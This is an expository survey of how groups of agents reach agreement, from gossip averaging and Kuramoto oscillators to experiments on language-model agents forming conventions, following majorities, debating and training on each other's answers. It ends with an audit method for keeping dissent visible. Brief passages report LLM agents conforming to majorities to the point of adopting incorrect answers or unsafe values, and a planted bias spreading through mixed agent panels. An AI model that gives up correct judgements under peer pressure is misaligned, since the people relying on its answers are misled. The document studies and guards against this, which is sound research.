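Suppose twenty robots work in a warehouse with no central controller. They may need equal states, such as the same estimate of the temperature; a shared convention, such as which side to keep to when they meet in a corridor; and complementary roles, such as cleaning different rooms.

A consensus term only pushes agents toward equal states. This works well when they are estimating a temperature, because the average of many readings is usually a good estimate. But if half the robots in a corridor keep left and half keep right, averaging their positions moves them all to the middle, where they collide. Cleaning robots that all follow the same plan also crowd into one room.

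Agents may need a coordinator even when all their states count equally. To move towards the group's average, they need either a central component that collects every state or a way for every agent to hear from every other. With gossip averaging, each agent needs only its neighbours' states.

### Agreement by gossip

Gossip leads to agreement if information can reach every agent and the mixing continues. The links need not all exist at once. Suppose three robots hold the values 2, 4 and 9. Every morning the first and second robots meet and average their values, and every afternoon the second and third do the same. After one day the robots hold 3, 6 and 6, and after two days 4.5, 5.25 and 5.25. The gap between the first robot and the other two shrinks to a quarter of its size each day, and all three approach their original average of 5, although the first and third never meet.

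Agents can also keep meeting and never agree if the averaging weakens too fast. Suppose two robots close a quarter of the gap between them at their first meeting, a ninth of the remaining gap at their second, a sixteenth at their third, and so on. At least half the original gap remains however often they meet. If they instead close a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the gap shrinks toward zero. An engineer who weakens the averaging during training may therefore leave some disagreement permanently.

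### How the network sets the speed

Now take a ring of 32 agents. In each round, every agent replaces its value with the equally weighted average of its own and its two neighbours' values. The disagreement that lasts longest is a smooth wave around the ring, with high values on one side and low values on the other. Averaging three adjacent points on this wave keeps its shape but multiplies its height by

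μ = (1 + 2 cos(2π/32)) / 3 = 0.987

The spectral gap is 1 − μ, here 0.013, and a larger gap means faster agreement. After t rounds the wave's height is μᵗ times its original value, so reducing it to a tenth takes ln 10 / (−ln μ) rounds, or about 180. If all 32 agents are connected to each other and weight everyone equally, they agree exactly after one round.

On large rings, the spectral gap shrinks with the square of the number of agents, so a ring of 64 needs about 720 rounds. This may help explain why, in Kong and colleagues' experiments, uncontrolled gossip early in training reduced accuracy more with 64 workers than with 32.

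A few more links per agent can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose each of the 32 agents has a different five-digit binary label, and agents are neighbours if their labels differ in exactly one digit. Each agent then has five neighbours, and with equal weights, six rounds are enough to cut disagreement tenfold. The table compares the arrangements, counting one message each time an agent or coordinator sends a value to one recipient.

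| Arrangement of 32 agents | Links per agent | Rounds for a tenfold cut | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | about 180 | about 11,500 |
| Binary labels | 5 | 6 | 960 |
| All connected | 31 | 1 | 992 |
| Central coordinator | 1 | 1 | 64 |

Averaging through a central coordinator takes by far the fewest messages, but it stops if the coordinator fails. If a ring loses one agent, it becomes a line, and the remaining agents can still reach agreement.

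An agent on a ring that compares itself only with its neighbours will see near-agreement well before the whole group agrees. A pattern that alternates between high and low from one agent to the next shrinks to a third of its size each round, so sharp differences between neighbours soon disappear. In the smooth wave that remains, neighbours differ by at most about a tenth of the difference between opposite sides of the ring.

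### Coordination with a threshold

Some agents have to coordinate on a rhythm, which keeps changing, so they cannot simply settle on a fixed value. The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced the standard model of this in 1975. Each of N oscillators has a phase θᵢ, which is its position in a repeating cycle, and a natural frequency ωᵢ, which is the speed at which it would run alone. Its phase changes at the rate

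ωᵢ + (K/N) × sum over j of sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where K is the coupling strength. An oscillator slightly behind the others speeds up, and one slightly ahead slows down.

Two oscillators can run at the same speed without being in phase. If their natural frequencies differ by 1, they can match speeds only if the coupling strength K is at least 1. At K = 2, the naturally faster one stays 30 degrees ahead.

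In a larger group, each phase can be drawn as an arrow of length one on a clock face. The length of the average arrow, r, measures the group's order. It is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. The group pulls on each oscillator with strength Kr, so an oscillator can lock to the common rhythm only if its natural frequency is within Kr of the group's.

This creates a feedback loop. When r is small, the pull is weak, few oscillators lock, and r stays small. Above a critical coupling, K_c, a small cluster can pull in enough others to sustain itself. In a very large group where everyone is connected,

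K_c = 2 / (π g(0))

where g(0) is the height of the distribution of natural frequencies at its centre. A Lorentzian distribution is bell-shaped with heavy tails, and half the oscillators lie within its half-width γ of the centre. Its central height is 1/(πγ), so

K_c = 2γ, and r = √(1 − K_c/K) when K is above K_c

With γ = 0.5, the threshold is 1. There is no lasting order at K = 0.9, and the order is 0.30 at K = 1.1. At K = 2 it is about 0.71, but only 78 per cent of the oscillators have locked, and the rest keep drifting in and out of step.

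The linear model in the second section has no such threshold, because any λ above zero reduces the spread. With oscillators, an engineer could raise the coupling for some time without any lasting effect, then see order appear after one more small increase.

*Synchronization Dynamics of Heterogeneous, Collaborative Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mitra, 2025) applies an extended Kuramoto model to AI agents. An agent's phase represents its progress through a task, its natural frequency represents its processing speed, and an added amplitude represents its influence. The paper tests the model by simulating these equations, without language models or other working AI agents, so the model's application to real agents is so far an analogy.

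The analogy is also loose. A phase repeats, so an agent that has completed a full cycle looks the same as one that has not started. Mitra treats perfect synchrony as completion of the task, but agents can be synchronized at any stage of their work. The order measure is supposed to run from 0 to 1, but with one simulation's settings, the equations give a value of about 2.4 because the amplitudes grow.

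### When peers drown out the world

Oscillators can also serve as an agent's internal control system. Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Collective decision making by embodied neural agents*, simulated ten agents, each with two sensors and four oscillators. Two oscillators respond to the sensors, and the phase difference between the other two steers the agent. The agents start from the same point, facing different directions, and have to gather at one of two light sources, one 80 per cent as bright as the other. Each agent also gives off the stimulus it senses, which attracts the others.

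The researchers varied the coupling among an agent's oscillators, its sensitivity to the light sources, and the strength of social influence. Groups agreed when these three were balanced. In the example runs, agents with weak social influence went to whichever source lay in their original direction. With moderate influence they grouped together early, but with strong influence some steered away from both sources. When the internal coupling was low, the agents moved in close alignment but did not all reach a source. In the averaging models, stronger social influence still leads to agreement on something, whereas here it could prevent agents from choosing either source.

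Coucke and colleagues also measured how closely the oscillators of different agents varied together. This is direct evidence about internal states, but it comes from hand-built controllers rather than trained networks. In part of the range where groups agreed, the agents' oscillators varied together more closely. But when the internal coupling was stronger, groups could still choose the same source while the agents' oscillators became more independent, so a common decision did not always require close synchrony. The researchers say they cannot tell from their results whether synchrony improved the decisions.

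### Following the majority

When agents choose a shared convention, no option is correct, so they have to break a tie. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tests whether language-model agents can do this without being told to agree. Each agent supports one of two meaningless labels, such as k or z, and the group starts evenly split. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it which label each of the others supports, and asks it to choose one. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds.

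Let m be the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing k closely followed

½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

where β is the model's majority force. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses k with a probability of 0.69. This is higher than the current share of 60 per cent, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. The threshold is β = 1, which plays the same role as K_c in the Kuramoto model.

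A growing majority may stop short of unanimity. When the majority force, β, is 1.5, the majority levels off at about 93 per cent. In a nearly unanimous group of N agents, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is about N e^(−2β). Setting this to one gives De Marzo and colleagues' estimate of the β needed for full agreement, ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that value, a large group can become unanimous only through a rare series of chance events, and the average wait grows exponentially with the size of the group.

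In 20 simulations with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew. The estimated limit on group size for reaching consensus was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had higher limits, but this trend is based on only a few models from 2024 or earlier.

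No central agent decides for these groups, but every agent sees all the choices, so some component still has to collect them and pass them on. The formula also depends on the labels being meaningless. When the labels were "yes" and "no", the models were so biased toward "yes" that the formula failed even when the program randomly swapped the labels.

De Marzo cautions in ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that majority-following is a basic ingredient of coordination, not proof that agents can work together on complex tasks. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that the same tendency can lead agents to adopt incorrect answers and unsafe values.

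### Conventions from meetings in pairs

A group can form a convention even if no agent sees the whole group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies this with a naming game. The program pairs two agents at random, and each picks a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its own last five games, and its prompt does not mention that it belongs to a group.

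Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and groups as large as 200 also reached agreement. In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 70B almost always kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. This accounts for much of the agreement, because letters that happened to match early on spread.

The agents' responses to their past games biased which letter won, even when agents tested alone had no preference. In their first game, the Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. By the third game, they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time. After two mismatches in which an agent played M and then Q, it chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. After two mismatches in which it played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Testing agents only before they have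 any history would not detect this bias.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was the convention. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. The 2 per cent figure came from Llama 3 agents with a shorter memory and a different time limit, so it is not directly comparable with the other models' results.

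This interpretation is contested. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to the critique named in its title. If models read about naming games during training, they might reproduce the expected result without discovering a convention through interaction. That could explain why the agents converge, but it is less clear how it would explain the preference for M over Q, since the standard theory treats all names alike.

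Later work examines where such biases come from. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that interaction can strengthen individual biases, create new ones or reverse existing ones, and that these effects do not change in a simple way with group size. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) proposes a method for separating conformity from the agents' own biases when the agents are arranged on a square grid.

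### Names that combine evidence

A naming game can do more than pick an arbitrary label. In collective predictive coding, a theory developed by the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi and co-workers, agents use one to build shared categories. Two agents observe the same object, and each forms its own internal state from what it senses. The speaker proposes a name that fits its state. The listener accepts this name in place of its current one with probability

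min(1, P(listener's state | proposed name) / P(listener's state | current name))

If the current name gives the listener's state a probability of 0.6 and the proposed name gives it 0.2, the listener accepts one time in three. The agents then swap roles and continue.

This is a form of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method in statistics. The speaker proposes a name based on its own evidence, and the listener uses its own evidence to decide whether to accept it. If the agents' internal states stay fixed, each name eventually comes up as often as it would if one observer had combined both agents' evidence, even though neither agent reveals its internal state. The guarantee depends on agents accepting names by this rule. An agent that accepts a name only because it is popular adds no evidence of its own.

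### When one answer can be better

Agents often have reasons to prefer one answer, and they may trust some peers more than others. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran 9,600 groups of 32 language-model agents for eight rounds. The agents either chose between two answers to a maths problem or said whether they agreed with a political statement. For the maths problems, each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem, and for the political statements, each had a different personal profile. Every link in the network was either friendly or unfriendly, and agents received their messages sorted by type of link.

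El and colleagues had each agent vote five times per round and took the average of its votes, which could range from −1 to 1, as its opinion. A group average of zero can mean that the agents have split into two firm camps or that none of them has a firm view. To tell these apart, they also calculated conviction, the mean of the squared opinions. Conviction is 1 in a polarised group with half the agents at 1 and half at −1, but only 0.04 in an indifferent group with half at 0.2 and half at −0.2.

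Most groups began closer to indifference and moved towards consensus or polarisation. On the maths problems, wrong majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong, for all four models. On the political statements, majorities moved from left to right more often than the reverse. An observer can check whether these shifts are improvements only on the maths problems.

To predict these changes, El and colleagues fitted a model much like the majority-force formula, except that an agent responds to its own neighbours instead of the whole group. Writing the two answers as +1 and −1, the probability that agent i next chooses +1 is

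σ(a × sum of friendly neighbours' choices + b × sum of unfriendly neighbours' choices + gᵢ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a and b are the weights of the two kinds of link, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning. Suppose an agent with no leaning has two friendly neighbours and one unfriendly neighbour, all choosing +1. If a is 0.5 and b is −0.2, the sum is 0.8, and the agent chooses +1 with a probability of 0.69.

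The model predicted agents' next choices with 75 to 86 per cent accuracy, on a measure on which assuming that nobody changes scores 50 per cent. Accuracy fell to 61 to 77 per cent when it predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions. The details of the network sometimes added little to these longer predictions. On maths problems with networks not used for fitting, the model scored 68.4 per cent for Gemma, Google's open model, against 68.3 for a simpler model that pulls every agent towards the group's average. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, however, the scores were 77.2 and 57.2.

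The approach also predicted the next choices of agents in a mixed group of 64, half based on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent for both kinds of question, so the pattern is not limited to groups of small, identical models.

In the fitted models, friendly links drew agents' answers together more strongly than unfriendly links drove them apart, which favours consensus over a lasting split into two camps. Agents with the correct answer also had more influence than those with the wrong one, whereas plain averaging does not weight agents by correctness. The fit does not show why. Correct agents may give better reasons, or the other agents may already lean towards the correct answer more than the model estimates.

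Repeated runs of a group with the same agents, question and network often ended differently. The model typically predicted the share of each type of outcome to within 3 to 5 percentage points, but it could not reliably predict how a particular group would end up.

### Different parts of one task

Complementary roles require agents to differ in useful ways. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied this with a game in which each agent names a whole number and the group's numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate, see one another's numbers or find out how many others are playing. If ten agents all name the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they cannot reach a target of 57.

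In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each extra group member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 per cent. Random differences presumably helped stop the agents from all making the same adjustment.

To detect coordination, Riedl looks for synergy, information that several agents' actions provide together but not separately. For example, seeing one of two tossed coins says nothing about whether they match, but seeing both settles it. One of the tests calculates

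I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − sum over agents k of I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's number is from an equal share of the target, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A positive result means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. The test can miss synergy when agents behave alike, because it subtracts the same information several times.

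Synergy could come from stable roles or from agents happening to react in step, so Riedl compares the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents, which removes any stable roles. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others.

The main experiment tested 200 groups of ten agents with each of three prompts. With a plain prompt, the groups showed synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When the prompt also included an instruction to think about what the others might do, the agents' differences complemented one another in a way that served the shared target. Yet success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

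The game also retains a small central component that adds up the numbers and sends everyone the result. The agents worked out their own contributions during play, but the researcher supplied their personas.

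## How can agents be coordinated while dissent stays visible?

The agents in Riedl's number game had to differ to succeed. Agents that judge the same case often have to settle on one answer, but their differences are still worth keeping because they can point to mistakes. Designers can preserve those differences by coupling the agents less, coupling only part of each agent, or changing what the agents learn from. Each option has drawbacks, and the evidence ranges from experiments with language models to purely mathematical models of opinion.

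### Coupling less, or for a shorter time

Suppose five agents have private targets that equal the truth plus independent noise of the same variance. In the linear model, with s = 1/(1 + λ), each agent's error variance is (1 + 4s²)/5 of its original value, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is (1 − s²)/(1 + 4s²).

| λ | Each agent's error variance | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
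| 0 | 100 per cent | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56 per cent | 0.20 |
| 1 | 40 per cent | 0.38 |
| 4 | 23 per cent | 0.83 |
| Without limit | 20 per cent | 1 |

A coupling strength of 0.5 achieves more than half of the improvement from full agreement, with a correlation of only 0.20. The average of the five agents is equally accurate in every row, so weak coupling is a disadvantage only when agents have to act on their own answers. But even a low correlation can make unanimous answers much less reliable.

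An engineer can also weaken the coupling over time. In *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) model a "hardening of positions", in which agents give less and less weight to others. Roughly, they show that the agents still reach consensus if the weights they give to others add up to infinity over time. If the weights shrink faster, some disagreement can survive, as it did between the two robots in the previous section whose averaging weakened too fast. In deep networks, the right schedule also depends on what the engineer couples, since network weights need to stay close early in training, while predictions can be coupled later.

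A third way to limit the coupling is to keep each agent's first opinion in every update, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. In an example of theirs that Hegselmann and Krause cite, four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third agent listens only to itself, so everyone would end at 75 if the updates didn't include first opinions. Including them preserves a visible split, but the final values don't show that one agent started at 85.

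### Sharing only part of the state

Instead of pulling weakly on everything, a consensus term can pull on only part of an agent's representation. If agent i has a shared part sᵢ and a private part pᵢ, its loss becomes

fᵢ(sᵢ, pᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖sᵢ − s̄‖²

where s̄ is the average of the shared parts. The penalty does not mention pᵢ, so the agents are free to encode different things there. The separation is incomplete if earlier layers feed both parts, because the pull on the shared part changes those layers too.

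COLA works on a similar principle, since each unit combines a common code with its own observation. DiCo applies the principle to policies by adding an individual deviation to a shared component. The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Lee and colleagues' layer-sharing experiment. Sharing the first one or two layers of an AlexNet-like network left the ensemble's accuracy almost unchanged, but sharing more layers reduced it.

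A private part does not guarantee dissent, because a network may learn to ignore it and answer from the shared part. The agents would then differ privately but not vote independently. An engineer could check for this by replacing an agent's private part with the one it has for a different picture and seeing whether its answer changes. This check is an inference from how such networks work, and it would show only that the private part affects the answer, not that it helps catch errors.

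### Averaging only with nearby agents

Bounded confidence limits whom an agent listens to. In each round, the agent averages its own opinion with those that differ from it by no more than a threshold ε, and ignores the rest:

xᵢ(t+1) = average of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

The average includes the agent itself. Because opinions move, the set of agents it listens to can change from round to round.

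Take six agents at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with ε = 1. Each agent can hear its immediate neighbours, so a chain of influence links the whole group. The agents at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards first and then pull the others towards two separate clusters. After five rounds, the third and fourth agents hold 1.89 and 3.11, too far apart to hear each other. One round later, three agents hold 1.67 and three hold 3.33, and nothing changes after that. Plain averaging with the same weights in every round would have brought all six to 2.5.

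This outcome is typical. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) states that the process stops after a finite number of rounds and leaves camps at least ε apart. A break in the chain is irreversible, according to *A rigorous formulation of and partial results on Lorenz's "consensus strikes back" phenomenon* (2021). For opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012) estimates about 1/(2ε) camps. The six agents' threshold, ε, is a fifth of their range, which gives an estimate of 2.5 camps, and they formed two.

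The threshold is hard to use as a control. *When open mindedness hinders consensus* (Schawe and Hernández, 2020) found that consensus among agents with different thresholds can reappear at levels of confidence where a group with equal thresholds would break up. An engineer who adjusts ε to get a particular amount of diversity may therefore get a sudden jump instead.

Bounded confidence keeps large disagreements and removes small ones. Each camp becomes uniform, so a three-to-three split leaves two opinions rather than six. A lone agent outside everyone's range stays visible and unchanged but has no influence, even if it is right. These results come from opinion models in which the agents don't learn. If the rule were applied to hidden states, it might also separate agents that agree, because two equivalent networks can have hidden states that are far apart.

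### Talking together, acting separately

If a group needs only one action, its members can vote on it without revising their opinions, and the record of votes preserves the dissent. If the group can take several actions at once, its members may not need to agree on one. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, compare two arrangements for language-model agents. Under explicit consensus, the agents discuss a problem and then all carry out one plan, usually chosen by majority vote. Under implicit consensus, they have the same discussion, but each agent then chooses its own action.

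Wu and Ito used three simulated tasks of 20 to 30 rounds. In the first, drones on a 10-by-10 grid respond to up to three emergencies at a time, which can move or change in severity. The drones have different instructions, such as putting casualties or power lines first, and some of the reports they receive conflict. In the second task, agents choose which points in a 50-point network to fact-check while an adversary spreads false claims. In the third, agents contribute to a public good that is funded only if total contributions reach a changing threshold.

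| Measure | Explicit consensus | Implicit consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies contained in time | 67.9 per cent | 95.2 per cent |
| Network still misinformed at the end | 46.0 per cent | 28.6 per cent |
| Rounds in which the public good received funding | 76.5 per cent | 89.4 per cent |

Implicit consensus did better with all five language models tested, but the published averages have no error bars, and Wu and Ito call the study exploratory.

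To measure how much the agents differed, Wu and Ito took the distance of each agent's action from the group's average action:

dᵢ = ‖aᵢ − μ‖

They then averaged dᵢ over the agents. In one logged round, three drones went to squares (5, 5), (6, 6) and (4, 5), so their average position was (5, 5.33) and their average distance from it was 0.86. Coverage of emergencies was below 80 per cent when this average distance was near zero, highest when it was between about 2 and 3.5, and lower again when it was very large.

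Much of this benefit probably comes from division of labour. Under explicit consensus, every drone goes to the same square even when there are three emergencies, and the simulation penalises cases where more than two drones crowd one place and leave another uncovered. A random strategy covered 75.4 per cent of emergencies, more than explicit consensus did. A fairer comparison would be with a group that agrees on a plan sending each drone somewhere different. The amount of deviation needed also depends on the map, since two emergencies in opposite corners require much more than two in neighbouring squares.

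Drones with identical instructions that talked and chose separately covered 89.2 per cent of emergencies, while drones with different instructions that did not talk covered 84.3 per cent. Freedom to act separately therefore accounts for most of the gain over explicit consensus, with discussion and different roles adding smaller amounts. The figures are not entirely consistent. Wu and Ito describe low-diversity teams as having a deviation near zero, yet those teams covered 91.8 per cent of emergencies under implicit consensus, well above the level they report for uniform groups.

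Random differences did not produce the same benefit. Wu and Ito simulated agents that hold one number each and update it by

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α)xᵢ(t) + αμ(t) + γ(a*(t) − xᵢ(t)) + βεᵢ(t)

Here α is the pull towards the group's average μ, γ is the pull towards the best current action a*, and β sets the amount of random noise. Performance usually fell as β rose. A little noise reportedly helped in a narrow range of settings, which is difficult to explain because the equation is linear, so noise that averages to zero cannot bring the agents closer to the target in expectation. The reported benefit may be due to chance. Randomness can still help identical agents break a tie, as it seems to have done in Riedl's game.

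Implicit consensus is limited because some decisions allow only one action. For example, a hospital cannot both discharge a patient and keep them in. The experiments also measured how far apart the agents' actions were, but not whether their judgements contained different errors. All the drones read the same discussion, so they could go to different squares and still believe the same false report.

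### Training on different solutions

Agents that start as copies of one language model can diverge if each learns from its own work. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) used three copies of a model to produce first answers and three more as critics. The critics read the other agents' answers and write improved ones. The method has no access to true labels, so the majority answer at the end of the debate counts as correct. Each answering agent trains on its own first answers that matched the majority. Each critic trains on its own debates in which it ended at the majority answer, including some where it began with a different one. The cycle can then repeat.

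Over five cycles, accuracy on MATH test problems rose from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent with Phi-3, a small open model, and from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent with Mistral 7B. When Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model on the pooled solutions, its accuracy stopped rising after one cycle and then fell.

They tracked diversity with several measures, each of which captures something different:

- how improbable one critic's response is according to another critic, which rose over the cycles;
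- how dissimilar the responses are after a separate encoder turns them into lists of numbers, which stayed about the same;
- the share of agents whose final answer differs from the majority, which also held steady;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' responses, with probabilities supplied by another language model, which stayed above that of the single-model method.

Diversity under the single-model method dropped sharply on the second and third of these measures. However, the encoder measure covers only responses that reached the majority answer, so it shows that the agents explain the same answer in different ways. The first measure could rise just because each critic develops its own style. The share of differing answers is more relevant to error-checking, but it does not show whether the dissenters were right. Subramaniam and colleagues also found that diversity and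 accuracy rose together across cycles, but this could happen with any two quantities that grow with training.

After one cycle, separate training beat the single trained model on MATH for all four base models, by 2.0 to 5.0 points. Each score had a standard error of about 2 points, but the consistent direction makes chance a less likely explanation. Simpler substitutes did not work as well. Giving each agent a different identifying label left Llama 3 at 50.8 per cent, against 57.4 with separate training, and raising the temperature of the single model was also less effective. Using different models is not enough either, since the planted bias in Ganesh and colleagues' hiring panels also spread through mixed groups.

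The method takes a lot of compute because it trains and runs six models. Like MACA, it passes on the majority's mistakes, because the training data leave out correct answers that the majority rejected. If the only agent with the right answer gives in during the debate, its critic can even be trained on that debate as an example of a successful correction. This follows from how the method selects its data, although Subramaniam and colleagues do not report how often it happens.

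### Rewarding difference directly

It might seem simpler to put diversity into the training loss. Jeffares and colleagues study a loss that does this:

average individual loss − β × diversity

With β at 0, the members train independently. With β at 1, the loss equals that of the group's combined prediction, so this is the joint training that did badly on ImageNet. Above 1, the loss has no lower limit. In the three-agent example, the average individual squared error is 4 plus the spread, so with β = 1.1 the loss is 4 − 0.1 × spread. The agents can lower it indefinitely by moving apart around the same average, without making the group's answer any more accurate.

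As β approaches 1, joint training leads to learner collusion, the cancelling shifts described earlier. Jeffares and colleagues looked for it in three ways on four tabular datasets. First, they found that diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and then rose steeply near 1, often to well above the group's own squared error. Second, they subtracted each member's average offset from the group's predictions. This cannot change the group's prediction, but it removed around half of the apparent diversity under joint training. Third, they dropped some members at random. This greatly increased the error of jointly trained groups, because the remaining members' shifts were no longer cancelled out, but had little effect on the other groups.

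The damage mostly appeared close to full joint training, so a small reward for difference may be safe. Jeffares and colleagues suggest further work on partial joint training, but they mainly recommend independent training. Anyone who rewards diversity can use the second and third tests to check whether the members have learned different things or only shifted their predictions apart.

### Discarding extreme values

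An agent that never averages its estimates with its teammates' can take over the team's shared estimates. Resistant averaging guards against this by ignoring the most extreme values. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version in which each agent discards up to H of the received values above its own and up to H of those below, then averages the rest with its own. If H is 1 and an agent that holds 4 receives 2, 3, 5 and 50, it discards 2 and 50 and stays at 4, whereas a plain average would have moved it to 12.8.

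Agents in these teams exchange lists of weights, and trimming each weight separately lets an attacker shift every weight within the accepted range. For linear models, Figura and colleagues have each agent calculate what its neighbours' weights would predict for the current situation and trim those predictions instead, so an attacker can influence only one number at a time. They prove that the cooperative agents' estimates converge to a common, bounded value if no agent has more than H hostile neighbours and the network has enough links to stay connected after trimming.

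The rule does not distinguish a hostile agent from a well-informed one. Suppose the correct value is 3, one agent holds 3 and the other four hold 9. Each of the four discards the 3 and stays at 9. The agent at 3 discards one of the 9s, averages the remaining four values and moves to 7.5. After a few more rounds it is close to 9. Plain averaging would have taken the group to 7.8, so the protection makes the answer worse and removes the only dissent.

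Discarding values also distorts honest differences when there is no attacker. Figura and colleagues show that the estimates may settle some distance from the true team average. This distance grows with the differences between the agents' rewards and disappears when all the cooperative agents receive the same reward. Resistant averaging is therefore most accurate when the agents have least to learn from one another. A designer could limit the loss by recording every discarded value for a person to inspect, which would keep it visible without letting it affect the average. This suggestion is an inference and is not part of the proofs.

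### An audit of five agents

Every remedy can fail, so a group's owner needs a way to check how much dissent has survived. Some steps in the following audit are better supported than others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Record every agent's answer before any exchange | Tested as a measurement: Lorenz and colleagues did it with people, Samanta and colleagues with language models |
| Keep one checker uncoupled | Inferred: experiments have used uncoupled groups for comparison, which is a different job from checking a coupled group |
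| Compare error correlation before and after, on cases with known answers | Partly tested: Kim and colleagues measured shared errors between separate models, but the comparison across an exchange is inferred |
| Report the initial split beside the final answer | Inferred from the arithmetic of independent votes |

Suppose five agents answer 200 yes-or-no questions, and an auditor knows the right answers. Four of them then exchange views and answer again, and their majority answer becomes final. The fifth agent, the checker, never sees what the others said.

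Before the exchange, each agent is wrong on 60 questions, and any two agents are both wrong on 26. If p is the share of questions an agent gets wrong, the error correlation is

(share both get wrong − p²) / (p(1 − p))

which here is (0.13 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.19. After the exchange, each of the four coupled agents is wrong on only 50 questions, but any two of them are both wrong on 44. The correlation has risen to (0.22 − 0.0625)/0.1875, or 0.84. With 200 questions, the uncertainty in such a correlation can be nearly 0.1, so this rise is clear, but a rise from 0.19 to 0.25 would not be.

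Individual accuracy has improved from 70 to 75 per cent, but group accuracy has not changed. The majority of the five first answers was right on 152 questions, and the final answer is also right on 152. The four coupled agents are now unanimous on 176 questions and right on 136 of those, or 77 per cent, so an answer they all share is barely more likely to be right than the group's usual answer.

The initial split is more informative.

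| Split of the five first answers | Questions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 60 | 57 (95 per cent) |
| 4–1 | 80 | 60 (75 per cent) |
| 3–2 | 60 | 35 (58 per cent) |

The checker helps in a similar way. Of the 48 questions that the group gets wrong, a member of the coupled four still dissents on 8, while the checker answers 23 correctly. It also disagrees with the group on 35 questions that the group gets right, so a person would have to review 58 disagreements to find 23 errors. The checker adds this work, and its knowledge no longer contributes to the final answer. If its answers start to influence the other agents, it stops being independent and the owner needs a new one.

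The auditor can estimate how much of the change comes from answering twice by asking the checker the same questions again without showing it anything new. It is better to do this with a whole uncoupled group. If the answers are numbers, the auditor can also test whether the initial differences are real by subtracting constant offsets and dropping each agent in turn, as Jeffares and colleagues did.

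If agents were trained with a consensus term, recording their first answers is not enough, because training had already coupled them. The owner has to train the checker without the consensus term and compare the coupled agents with an otherwise identical uncoupled group. Training the checker on different data would probably make its errors more distinct, but it would also make it harder to tell what caused any difference.

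For a new question whose answer nobody knows yet, the user could then receive the result as "yes, after a 3–2 split, with the checker against", even if the final vote was 4–0.
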